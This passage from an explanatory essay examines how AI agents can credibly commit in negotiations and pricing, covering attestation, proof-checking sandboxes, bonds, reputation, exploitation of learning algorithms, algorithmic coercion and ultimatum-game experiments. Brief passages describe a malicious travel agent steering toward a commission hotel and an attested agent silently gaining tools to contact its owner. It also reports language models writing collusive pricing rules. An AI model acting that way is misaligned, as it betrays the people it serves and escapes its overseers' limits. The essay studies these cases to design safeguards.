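Attestation is meant to show that the code the buyer read is the code now running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can issue a signed statement identifying the program inside it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a cryptographic alternative, in which an agent proves that its output came from a program with a particular fingerprint, and the proof fails if the owner swaps in different code.

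The buyer also needs to know what the program does, but many sellers will want to keep their code private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that attestation alone can't reassure him in that case, and suggests letting a language model read the code inside the sealed environment and publish a verdict tied to the code's fingerprint. That might work, but he would be relying on the model's judgement.

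Attestation also does not cover everything that shapes an agent's behaviour. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools. An agent that cannot at first contact its owner might later gain access to her messages and use it to ask for a lower floor.

Attesting a whole language model is hard. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds that hardware attestation is well suited to agents that run an open model locally, but usually infeasible for agents that call a large provider's model over the internet. Cryptographic proofs are slow. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that the proofs added 10 to 20 times the normal running time for networks the size of GPT-2, which was already small by then.

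A seller who only wants a price floor can avoid most of this by putting the floor in the code that executes the sale, outside the model. The buyer then only needs to check those few lines and confirm that no sale can bypass them.

### Contracts that execute automatically

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) designed a general gate of this kind. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock. Its software is open, and both parties verify it by attestation before they sign. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action unless the proof is valid.

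In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most €2,000, using only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better. The agent prefers a hotel rated 5 that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that this booking meets the family's limits, so the Airlock blocks it. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee until the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa, then releases it, so the agency can't collect early and the family can't withhold payment once the work is done. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold even if the agent is malicious, provided that the Airlock works and that the contract's models describe its tools correctly.

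A price floor could be another clause, but the Airlock controls only what passes through it. If the seller still has the car's title in her desk, she can sell the car over the phone for $9,000. To prevent that, the Airlock would have to hold the title, as it holds the passport in the travel example.

Who can cancel the contract also matters. The family and the agency each want to hold the other to their contract, whereas only the seller benefits from her floor. If she can end her contract at any time, the buyer can refuse and wait for her to do so. If it runs for 30 days, a patient buyer can wait until it expires.

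Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can make a payment or transfer automatic in a similar way. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that these contracts bind only what happens on the blockchain. Sun and colleagues add that a contract may be perfectly credible even when people feed it false information. They also note that whoever decides the order of transactions can profit from seeing other people's commitments first.

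### Posted bonds

If software can't prevent an agent from backing down, a bond can make doing so expensive. The $1,800 forfeit that holds a seller to a price of $9,800 is large enough only if whoever holds the bond always learns of a breach. If the seller has a 50% chance of hiding a cheaper sale, the bond has to be $3,600. So the buyer should check who holds the money, how they would find out about a breach, and whether they might quietly give it back.

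Bonds also get expensive at scale. An operator selling 10,000 cars would have to tie up $18 million to back all the sales at once with separate $1,800 bonds. If it posted only one bond, it could forfeit that bond on the first concession and then concede to every other buyer without penalty. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work poorly when breaking a commitment can occasionally pay a very large amount, and they cite a $20 million loss from an exploit of this kind.

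### A reputation shared by many copies

An agent with no bond and no readable code can still be believable if it has turned down good offers before. Game theorists study this with the chain-store problem, which the economist Reinhard Selten posed in 1978. A chain has shops in many towns and faces one potential rival in each town in turn. Fighting a rival loses the chain money but might scare off later ones. In the last town, no rivals remain to scare off, so the chain won't fight there. Since everyone knows this, fighting in the second-last town can't scare anyone either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights.

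In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about the chain's motives to the problem. If rivals think there is even a slight chance that the chain always fights, an ordinary chain gains by fighting early on, because rivals may then take it for one that always fights.

Suppose an operator's agent sells identical cars to a line of buyers, each of whom sees how the earlier sales went. A buyer can pay $9,800 and gain $200, or insist on $8,200. Insisting gains him $1,800 if the agent gives in and nothing if it refuses, so it is better unless the chance of refusal is above 8/9, or about 89%.

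The last buyer does better to pay the asking price only if he is at least 89% sure (8/9) that the agent is bound, because a free agent would have no reason to refuse his lower offer. The buyer before him needs to be only 79% sure (8/9 × 8/9), since even a free agent might refuse him to convince the last buyer that it is bound. Refusing $8,200 costs the operator only $200, and each later buyer who pays the asking price brings in an extra $1,600. Each additional buyer in the line multiplies the required figure by 8/9 again, so with 40 buyers to go, a buyer who sees even a 1% chance that the agent is bound does better to pay.

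Identical copies could make a reputation for holding firm easier to build. A refusal by one copy of an agent is evidence about how all the others will behave, whereas buyers learn little about a salesperson's colleagues when that person refuses to budge. A concession by one copy is also evidence about the rest, which strengthens Schelling's reason for holding firm when many other deals are at stake.

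But the buyer has to know that he is facing the same agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that two agents built on the same model can behave differently if their operators configured them differently, and that even a single agent may give different responses to the same input. An operator could keep the agent's name but lower its minimum price. After an embarrassing concession, the operator could drop the name and start again under a new one. It could also fabricate the agent's record by having 40 fake customers pay $9,800. Sun and colleagues consider software agents more vulnerable to fake identities than people are.

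### What identity standards certify

Standards for identifying agents give limited help, because they mostly establish who an agent is. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that gives its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) notes that the card doesn't certify any limits on what the agent will do. A buyer might learn from the card that he is dealing with version 3 of a dealer's sales agent and still not know whether the agent can accept $9,000.

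Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards and guidance documents and found none that covers an agent's identity from registration to accountability for its behaviour. The most mature, a system called SPIFFE, proves that the other party is a trusted process but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and intended use, don't prove that an operator has deployed the model described.

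Only 21.9% of organisations give AI agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes a blockchain standard, ERC-8004, that goes beyond identity by adding registries for feedback about an agent and for checks on its work. These registries could support a reputation, but the operator can still change an agent that has a good record.

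### When being visibly bound makes an agent the victim

Better certification would not always help the agent's owner. Ao and Wu model a population in which people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. With the numbers they use for illustration, each player earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

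Some people are selfish and care only about these earnings. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so they value that outcome at 6 and prefer it to the 5 they could earn by cheating. Nobody can see which type another person is. Without AI, cooperation is impossible if fewer than half the people are conditional cooperators, because conditional cooperators are then too likely to meet a selfish person. They defect too, and everyone earns 1.

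Each person chooses between two AI agents, both free of charge, and the other side sees the choice. One agent, which Ao and Wu call "moral", can only cooperate. The other lets its user cooperate or not. Conditional cooperators cooperate with a moral agent because they know it will cooperate too. This is enough to attract users to the moral agent once more than a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators.

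Suppose a third are. In equilibrium, 60% of them, or a fifth of the whole population, choose the moral AI. Its users earn 3 from the third of people who return their cooperation and 0 from everyone else, so they average 1, the same as they would with no AI. The commitment does change how others behave, as its users hoped, but selfish people make the most money from it. They average 1.8 because they take 5 from every moral AI they meet.

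Ao and Wu then let the better-paid type become more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches a sixth, and by then nobody uses the moral AI. They call the technology "self-liquidating". Three extensions change where this process stops:

- **Imperfect observation.** If people see the other side's choice of AI only 80% of the time, the constraint wins less cooperation, and its users give it up sooner. The decline stops when conditional cooperators make up 21% of the population instead of 17%.
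- **A leaky constraint.** If the moral AI leaves its user free to defect one time in ten, the decline continues to about 15.5%. The user still looks bound and occasionally gets to cheat, so the AI stays attractive for longer.
- **Refusal to deal.** If people can walk away after seeing the other side's AI, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone earns 3, including the selfish. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model doesn't say which one would come about.

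The danger in the model comes from what the agent is bound to do. If a seller's agent must refuse anything below $9,800, the buyer has to choose between a bad price and no car. But an equally firm commitment to accept any price above $8,000 hurts the seller, because a buyer who can see it will offer $8,001. Tennenholtz's program can't be exploited this way because it cooperates only with a program that is bound to do the same.

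## Can a committed algorithm exploit rivals and learning software?

A person has to notice, understand and believe an agent's commitment before responding to it. Software that learns from experience can respond without doing any of this, because it repeats whatever has worked best so far. That may make the software easier to exploit than a person.

A small game shows what a committed player can gain. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

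| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 2 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from Up than from Down. If the leader can't commit, the follower expects Up and plays Left, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader visibly gives up the ability to play Up, the follower does better by playing Right, so the leader gets 3 and the follower still gets 1.

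The leader can get more by committing to a gamble. Suppose a device plays Up with probability p and Down otherwise, and the follower knows p but must choose before seeing the result. Left earns her p on average and Right earns her 1 − p, so she plays Right when p is below one half. The leader then averages 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p. At p = 0.49, the leader gets 3.49 on average and the follower gets 0.51, about half of what she had without the commitment.

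She can't check the probability of Up from a single round, because one Up is consistent with 49% as well as 100%. Over thousands of rounds, she can estimate it by counting how often Up occurs.

### Opponents that learn

Many learning algorithms have a guarantee called no regret. Over T rounds, the algorithm's total payoff is at least what it would have earned by repeating its best single action, minus a shortfall r(T) that becomes negligible per round as T grows. Designers like this guarantee because it holds against any opponent, but a patient opponent can also use it to predict how the algorithm will end up behaving.

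Suppose the follower in the game above is a no-regret learner whose shortfall over T rounds is at most the square root of T. The leader plays Up 40% of the time for 10,000 rounds, regardless of what the learner does.

1. Right earns the learner 0.6 a round on average and Left earns 0.4, so each round of Left costs it 0.2.
2. The total shortfall can't exceed 100, so the learner can play Left in at most 500 rounds, or 5% of them.
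3. The leader averages 3.4 when the learner plays Right and 1.4 when it plays Left. Its overall average is therefore at least 3.3.

The learner takes longer to learn the best response to a greedier mixture. If the leader plays Up 49% of the time, playing Left lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.02 a round, and over 10,000 rounds the guarantee allows the learner to play Left half the time. The leader might then average only 2.49. Over 100 million rounds, it can count on an average of 3.48. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, in any repeated game without negative payoffs, a player who repeats one fixed strategy against a no-regret learner gets roughly what it would get by publicly committing to that strategy.

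The leader doesn't have to bind itself or announce anything, because the learner reacts only to past results. But it does have to stick to its strategy, even though Up would give it 1 more in every round. If it switches to Up, the learner drifts back to Left and the leader gets 2.

A leader can also exploit a learner's reliance on past results. Suppose the leader plays Down for 5,000 rounds and then Up for 5,000. A learner that always picks the action with the best total so far will stay with Right almost throughout, because Left's total needs the whole second half to catch up. The leader averages about 3.5 and the learner about 0.5. Several standard learning algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they nearly always choose among the actions with the best average record. In *Strategizing against no-regret learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed that a player can sometimes get even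 more than the leader's payoff from a mean-based learner, but only if the learner has more than two actions.

Buyers' software can have the same weakness. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2018) studies a buyer whose value for an item changes from round to round. The seller knows only how likely each value is, but can take nearly all of the item's average value from a mean-based buyer. The seller first charges little for high bids, then charges more while the buyer's past results still favor bidding high. In the earlier example with values between 0 and 1, this would raise the seller's income from 0.25 a round, the most a fixed price can earn, to nearly 0.5.

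Some learning rules resist these tricks. Braverman and colleagues constructed a no-regret rule that limits the seller to what the best fixed price would earn. A stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, means that the learner could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues proved that nobody can get more than the leader's payoff from such a learner. But the leader still gets that payoff, which is 3.5 in the small game.

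The follower could do better only by accepting a small loss. Against the 49% mixture, playing Left lowers her payoff by 0.02 a round and cuts the leader's average from 3.49 to 1.49. A person might well think that worth doing, but a no-regret learner can't keep it up, because its guarantee rules out passing up even a small gain for long.

### High prices without threats

In pricing, the learner may profit along with the seller who exploits its predictability. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study two sellers with no costs and a buyer who will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and sellers who charge the same split it. Ordinary competition drives the price almost to zero, and no higher than 0.02 when there are 100 possible prices.

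Suppose one seller uses a no-regret algorithm while the other picks a random price between 0 and 1 each round. The algorithm faces the same odds as the earlier seller who had to guess her buyer's value, so its price settles near 0.5 and it earns an average of 0.25 a round. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5 and earns an average of 0.125, so the buyer pays an average of 0.375 a round.

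A better choice of random prices makes the learner almost indifferent between prices from about 0.36 to just under 1, with a slight preference for the highest. The learner then prices near 1, and the other seller usually undercuts it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated numerically that, with 100 possible prices, each seller earns about 0.36, so the buyer pays about 0.73. They proved only that the seller using random prices is guaranteed at least about 0.01.

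The random seller's prices don't depend on what the learner does, so it makes no threat to punish price cuts, which economists usually say collusion needs. It also doesn't need to be bound to its algorithm, because if the learner has no swap regret, neither seller could gain appreciably by switching to another. High prices between two algorithms are therefore poor evidence of commitment.

If both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, prices eventually fall to the competitive level. But even with only 20 possible prices, the proven upper limit on how long this takes includes a factor of 20^60, so it doesn't guarantee shoppers competitive prices within a practical time. In *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, Xu starts with two firms that follow fixed rules. When one switches to a learning algorithm, both prices rise or stay the same.

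### A fast algorithm and a slow rival

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) analyses a firm that combines commitment with speed to push up a rival's price. The rival can change its price once per period. The firm's algorithm sets a price at the start of the period, observes the rival's price, and reacts before the rival can move again. The speed advantage is measured by α, the share of the period that remains after the reaction. A firm that reprices every 15 minutes against a rival that reprices hourly has an α of 0.75.

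The algorithm follows what Brown and MacKay call a persistent rule. After each period, the firm remains tied to the rule with some probability, and otherwise it can write a new one. The rule sets a target price for each firm. The algorithm charges the fast firm's target price when the rival charges its own target price. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm switches to whatever price is most profitable for the fast firm at that moment, which usually means undercutting the rival.

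The rival cares only about profit in the current period, so it can't take part in collusion of the usual kind, where firms give up profit now to keep prices high later. It will charge its target price if

rival's profit at the target ≥ (1 − α) × its profit from another price before the algorithm reacts + α × its profit after the reaction

and this has to hold for every other price the rival might choose. In Brown and MacKay's example, goods cost nothing to make, and a firm charging p against a rival charging q sells 1 − 0.75p + 0.5q units. The table assumes that speed and commitment are either absent or complete.

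| Fast firm's advantage | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Commitment alone barely helps the firm that makes it, and the rival gains more, as in the earlier example of two shops. But if the algorithm can also react within the same period, even a rival that doesn't care about the future will raise its price to 2.15. If the algorithm had to wait until the next period, the rival could cut its price from 2.15 to 1.31 and earn about 1.29 in the meantime. When the algorithm reacts at once, the rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which earns it 0.76, the same as it earns by charging 2.15.

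The commitment has a less obvious role here than in the car sale, because the persistent rule works as a promise not to undercut a rival that obeys. Without that promise, the fast firm would be tempted to undercut. With the rival at 2.15, it could drop its price to about 1.38 and earn about 1.4 for a while instead of 1.21. A rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. The fast firm needs no commitment to undercut a rival that has cut its price, since doing so is already in its interest and therefore isn't a threat in Schelling's sense.

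The fast firm earns more than it would under full collusion because it doesn't have to share equally. It keeps its price below the rival's and takes more of the customers. Joint profits are slightly lower than under collusion (1.97 against 2.00), and the firms sell slightly less (0.98 units against 1.00). Brown and MacKay find that shoppers can end up worse off than under a cartel. The rival earns a little more than the 0.75 it had under ordinary competition, so the extra profit relative to ordinary competition comes from shoppers.

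The speed advantage has to be fairly large. In the same example with full commitment, the rival earns more than the fast firm when α is below about 0.4. The fast firm earns more than its share of collusive profits when α is above about 0.5, and the rival's price exceeds the collusive level when α is above about 0.8.

### When the slow rival is learning

So far the rival has known the algorithm's rule. Brown and MacKay also simulate a rival that sees only its own prices and profits. It tries two prices and keeps moving in whichever direction raises its profit. Online sellers who run simple price experiments do something similar. When two firms both learn this way and set prices at the same time, they end up at the competitive price of 1.00.

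Against this rival, the fast firm uses a smoother rule, charging a fixed fraction of the rival's price. With instant reactions, the best fraction is about 92%. A rival that raised its price by 0.10 would normally lose 0.075 units of sales, but it loses only about 0.03 when the algorithm follows the increase. To the rival, customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, so it keeps raising its price until it reaches 1.73.

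With α at 0.5, it stops at 1.33. In a simulated run with α at 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods, which is under three weeks if the rival reprices daily. Brown and MacKay repeated the simulation from 1,000 starting prices, and for every speed advantage there was a step size at which the rival reached the target in fewer than ten periods on average. Random changes in demand made individual runs noisier but did not change the average result.

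The smoother rule can't push the rival above the collusive price. The rival also does better than in the table, earning about 0.87 when the algorithm reacts immediately. It has correctly learned that a higher price increases its profit, but it can't detect that this is true only because of how the other firm's algorithm responds.

### Slow on purpose

Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, show that a firm can also gain from an algorithm that is slow to learn to cut its own price. This doesn't contradict Brown and MacKay, who study how quickly an algorithm reacts to a rival's price.

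Two firms each charge either a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 8. If both charge the low price, each loses 1. A firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 9 while the rival loses 3. The low price is therefore better for a firm whatever the other does. Each firm's algorithm starts with a 90% chance of charging the high price and reduces that chance at a rate that depends on a learning speed its owner chose at the outset. Prices always end up low, but the firms also count the profits they make while prices are falling.

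A firm gains 1 by switching to the low price if its rival's price is high, and 2 if its rival's price is low. So when one algorithm cuts its price quickly, the other has a stronger reason to follow. If the other firm's learning speed is 1, a firm does best with a speed of about 0.91. When both firms choose their speeds strategically, they settle at about 0.48. High prices then take 2.5 units of time to disappear, compared with 1.2 if both learned at speed 1. Each firm's average profit, with later profits counting for less, is about 4.3 instead of 2.5.

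More patient firms choose slower algorithms. But in markets where undercutting a high-priced rival is more tempting than matching a low-priced one, each firm wants its algorithm to learn as fast as possible.

Firms commit here by setting their algorithms' learning speed once and not changing it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues find that firms always prefer to learn faster near the competitive outcome, which suggests that they would speed up their algorithms as prices fell if they could. The researchers also start the model with high prices and leave open how the firms reached them.

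### Pricing rules that people write

Most online sellers who automate their prices use simple rules rather than learning algorithms. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had participants write such rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. Two participants' rules competed in each match, which lasted 50 periods. In each period, the seller with the lower price sold one unit, and a random draw settled ties. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and sellers had no costs. The rules took turns changing their prices. Each participant played five matches and could not change a rule during a match.

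Each rule specified a starting price, a response to winning the last sale, a response to losing it, and what to do at the price limits. A seller could keep the price after a win and undercut the other seller by 1 after a loss. The dashboard allowed 67,068 rules that behaved differently. Hillenbrand and colleagues compared them all by computer and found that any price from 2 to 10 could be stable. Over a match, two sellers whose rules start at 10 and match each other's prices earn about 250 each, while two whose rules stay at 2 earn about 50 each.

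The treatments copied features of real repricing tools. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could ask a language model for advice, and some could choose from ready-made strategies. Most of these features raised prices. Prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a tit-for-tat rule, which copies the other seller's behaviour. Adding advice from a language model did not raise them further. The increase came mainly from higher starting prices and more lenient rules, since prices stayed roughly level within a match.

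Hillenbrand and colleagues then let language models write the rules for both sides. Models that reason step by step before answering reached substantially higher prices than people did, often with tit-for-tat rules. Models without this ability undercut each other more and ended up with low prices.

Both participants were committed in every version of this experiment, and neither had a speed advantage. We therefore can't tell from it how much of the price increase came from commitment, and it doesn't test coercion. It does show that people with no way to communicate will write rules that keep prices up once a tool suggests how.

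### How much depends on the assumptions

Brown and MacKay's fast firm can earn more than its share of collusive profits even if its rule lasts only two periods on average, provided it reacts instantly and cares about the future almost as much as the present. Real sellers seem to change their rules less often than that. Brown and MacKay note that firms reprogram their software infrequently and that vendors tell customers to "set it and forget it". But infrequent changes don't show that a firm is unable to change its rule, and in the model, a firm that is free to rewrite its rule every period earns 0.82 at most.

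Pricing tools also differ greatly in speed. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documented that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. One vendor sells a basic tool that updates prices hourly and a premium version that reacts in 90 seconds, which would give the premium customer an α of about 0.98 against a basic one. The advantage disappears if the rival buys the premium version too.

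Giving both sellers equally fast algorithms may remove the uneven split of profits but leave prices high, so shoppers might not benefit. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers whose algorithms react quickly and stay fixed for a while, and find that this leads to collusion. Their main analysis excludes algorithms that make prices cycle, and assumes that a seller who is indifferent between two algorithms picks the one its opponent prefers.

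None of these models lets new sellers enter the market, although high prices should attract them. Brown and MacKay come closest by including additional slow rivals from the start. Even with ten slow rivals, prices are 18% above the competitive level, because the algorithm disciplines all of them at once. High prices look more fragile in the random-pricing model, where both sellers charge at least about 0.36. A newcomer who charged 0.35 would take every sale until the learner adjusted.

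MacKay told Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?*, that the research on coercive pricing had not looked at which companies use it. American regulators accuse Amazon of using a tool called Project Nessie to manipulate other shops' pricing algorithms, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that Amazon rejects the allegations.

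The weakest assumption may be that the rival will charge the price the fast firm wants. At the fast firm's most profitable target, 2.15, the rival would earn just as much by charging 1.14, which would cut the fast firm's profit from 1.21 to 0.82. If the rival committed to a price of 1.00, it would lose about 0.01 in profit and reduce the fast firm's profit to 0.75. A cautious fast firm would have to set a less ambitious target that gives the rival a reason to prefer it. Learning software will usually take the slightly more profitable option regardless of who else gains, but a person who can see what the algorithm is doing might refuse it.

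## Do people yield to a machine that will not move?

People often refuse a profitable deal that they think is unfair. Economists have studied this since 1982 with the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses, and if she refuses, both get nothing. The proposer can't improve the offer afterwards, so the responder is much like a buyer facing a seller who can't lower her price.

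A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In practice, most proposers offer 40–50% of the money and responders tend to reject offers below 30%, according to the summary in *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*. The $9,800 demand would leave the car buyer with $200, or 10%, of a $2,000 surplus.

The AI Alignment Forum's page *ultimatum game* reports that responders are far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 if they know that the rules prevent the proposer from offering more. This may not carry over to a seller whose agent can't go below $9,800. The experimenters imposed the proposer's limit, but the seller chose her agent's floor herself, and a buyer who knows this may hold it against her.

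### Low offers from a computer

In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted worse to low offers from humans than to low offers from computers. They argued that a computer's offer is less insulting because the computer has no intentions (recounted in Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*).

Later results are mixed. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, responders judged splits that also affected a third player, who had no say. They accepted 53% of offers from a computer and 52% from people. In a 21-round game in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI.

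Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in who gets the machine's share. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compared the ordinary game with a version in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game but 6.5% in the other version. Most refusals therefore seem to be attempts to take money away from the proposer, which is pointless if the proposer is a computer whose earnings go to nobody.

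In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) varied who could gain. They had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points in each of ten rounds, either with each other or with the language model GPT-5.4. Unlike in the ultimatum game, a responder who refused could make a counteroffer, but delay reduced what both sides could earn. GPT-5.4 almost always opened by offering 40 points. Refusing this offer could never earn a responder more, because even one who then won all 100 points would have kept only 40. The table shows how often people accepted opening offers of less than half.

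| Who made the offer | Who could gain from the proposer's share | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | That participant | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nobody | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Possibly another participant | 97.6% |

In the last condition, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving whatever an AI in the same role had earned against someone else. Participants had to work out for themselves that refusing an AI's offer might cost another person money. Only 26 people took part in each condition, and each answered about five opening offers, so the percentages are based on little data.

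An offer of 40% corresponds to a price of $9,200 for the car. At that price, the break-even acceptance rate is 83% if ordinary bargaining never fails. The seller's average gain would rise from $1,000 to only about $1,030 with 86% acceptance, and to about $1,170 with 97.6%.

The higher figure probably doesn't apply to the seller, because she chose to send a committed agent and keeps what it earns, whereas the people who might have lost money in Osaka were bystanders. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied a closer case, in which ChatGPT took over a human partner's decisions. People became less fair, trusting and cooperative, and Niszczota and Antoniou report that responders also demanded more before accepting ChatGPT's offers. A human beneficiary can therefore make people more or less likely to yield, since they may give in to spare a bystander or refuse in order to punish the person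 who sent the machine.

*Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) found that people mostly treated algorithms and humans alike, but would forgo more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. People can forgo money in this game by offering more or by refusing a low offer, and the result could reflect either.

Some people would rather not bargain with a machine. In an experiment with 480 participants, Erlei and colleagues (2022, *For What It's Worth*) let responders choose their opponent. Fu and colleagues note that many preferred a human even when this cost them money. A seller who uses an AI agent might lose such buyers before the agent names a price.

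### Extortion in a repeated game

A machine that deals with someone repeatedly can reward their cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile, and keep most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 how to do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested the idea on people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. In each round, each player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player earned nothing.

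Press and Dyson's extortion strategies enforce the rule

s_X − P = k(s_Y − P)

where s_X is the extortioner's average payoff, s_Y is the opponent's, P is the payoff from mutual defection, and k is greater than 1. If k is 3, the extortioner earns three cents above P for every cent the opponent earns above P. The opponent can't change this ratio. They can raise their own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much.

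The extortioner enforces the rule by randomising, with odds that depend only on the previous round. The strongest version in the experiment, with k equal to 3, used these odds:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 54% |
| The opponent defected | 0% |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in about 64% of rounds in the long run. The opponent then averages 19 cents a round, and the extortioner averages 37, which is more than the 30 cents it would get from mutual cooperation. Cooperating is the opponent's most profitable response, since always defecting would earn only 10 cents.

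Extortion in this sense is closer to a hard demand than to a ransom, because an opponent who never cooperates ends up no worse off than under mutual defection. Hilbe and colleagues explain that it also depends on commitment, because extortioners have to stick to their strategy, or at least change it more slowly than their opponents do. Two extortioners who meet each end up with 10 cents.

In the experiment, 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they also rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the student. The researchers didn't tell the students that their opponents were computers.

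The extortionate programs earned more than the students who faced them, but less than the generous programs did. The strongest extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents a round, while the students facing it made about 13. The generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7 cents. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion, compared with 68% against generosity. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one of the 30 facing generosity.

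A student who held out against the strong extortioner by cooperating 10% less lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret holding out as punishment, and more than half the students said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. But some of the students' resistance may have been habit. They cooperated 81% of the time if the program had cooperated in the previous round and 22% of the time if it hadn't. Anyone who returns the treatment they get will cooperate less with an extortioner, even without noticing that the split is unfair.

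### When people stop punishing

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the test with 256 students, using the strong extortioner and the strong generous program. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew they were playing a fixed computer program. Players each earned 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

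Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew about the program and played 500 rounds. Under those conditions, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students facing the extortionate program cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, it averaged 3.13 points, more than it could have earned from steady mutual cooperation. By Press and Dyson's rule, when the program averages 2.94, the student averages about 1.65.

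Neither condition was enough alone. When students knew about the program but played only 60 rounds, the two strategies earned about the same. When they played 500 rounds without knowing about it, they cooperated less with the extortioner as the game went on, and the generous strategy easily earned more.

This is the best evidence here that people eventually yield to a machine that won't move. However, the students who were told about the program learned both that resisting couldn't change their opponent's strategy and that no other person was taking their money. Only the first would help a seller who can prove that her agent is bound, because the buyer knows that the seller gets the money. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who follows a fixed strategy.

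People also try extortion on each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) that it worked only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down.

The incentives of the person demanding more also matter. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) offered a bonus to whichever player finished ahead. Extortioners then held firm when their partners defected to discipline them, and the partners gave in. A firm that rewards its negotiators for beating the other side, rather than for how much they bring in, might make them just as stubborn without any binding device.

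### Aggressive offers without commitment

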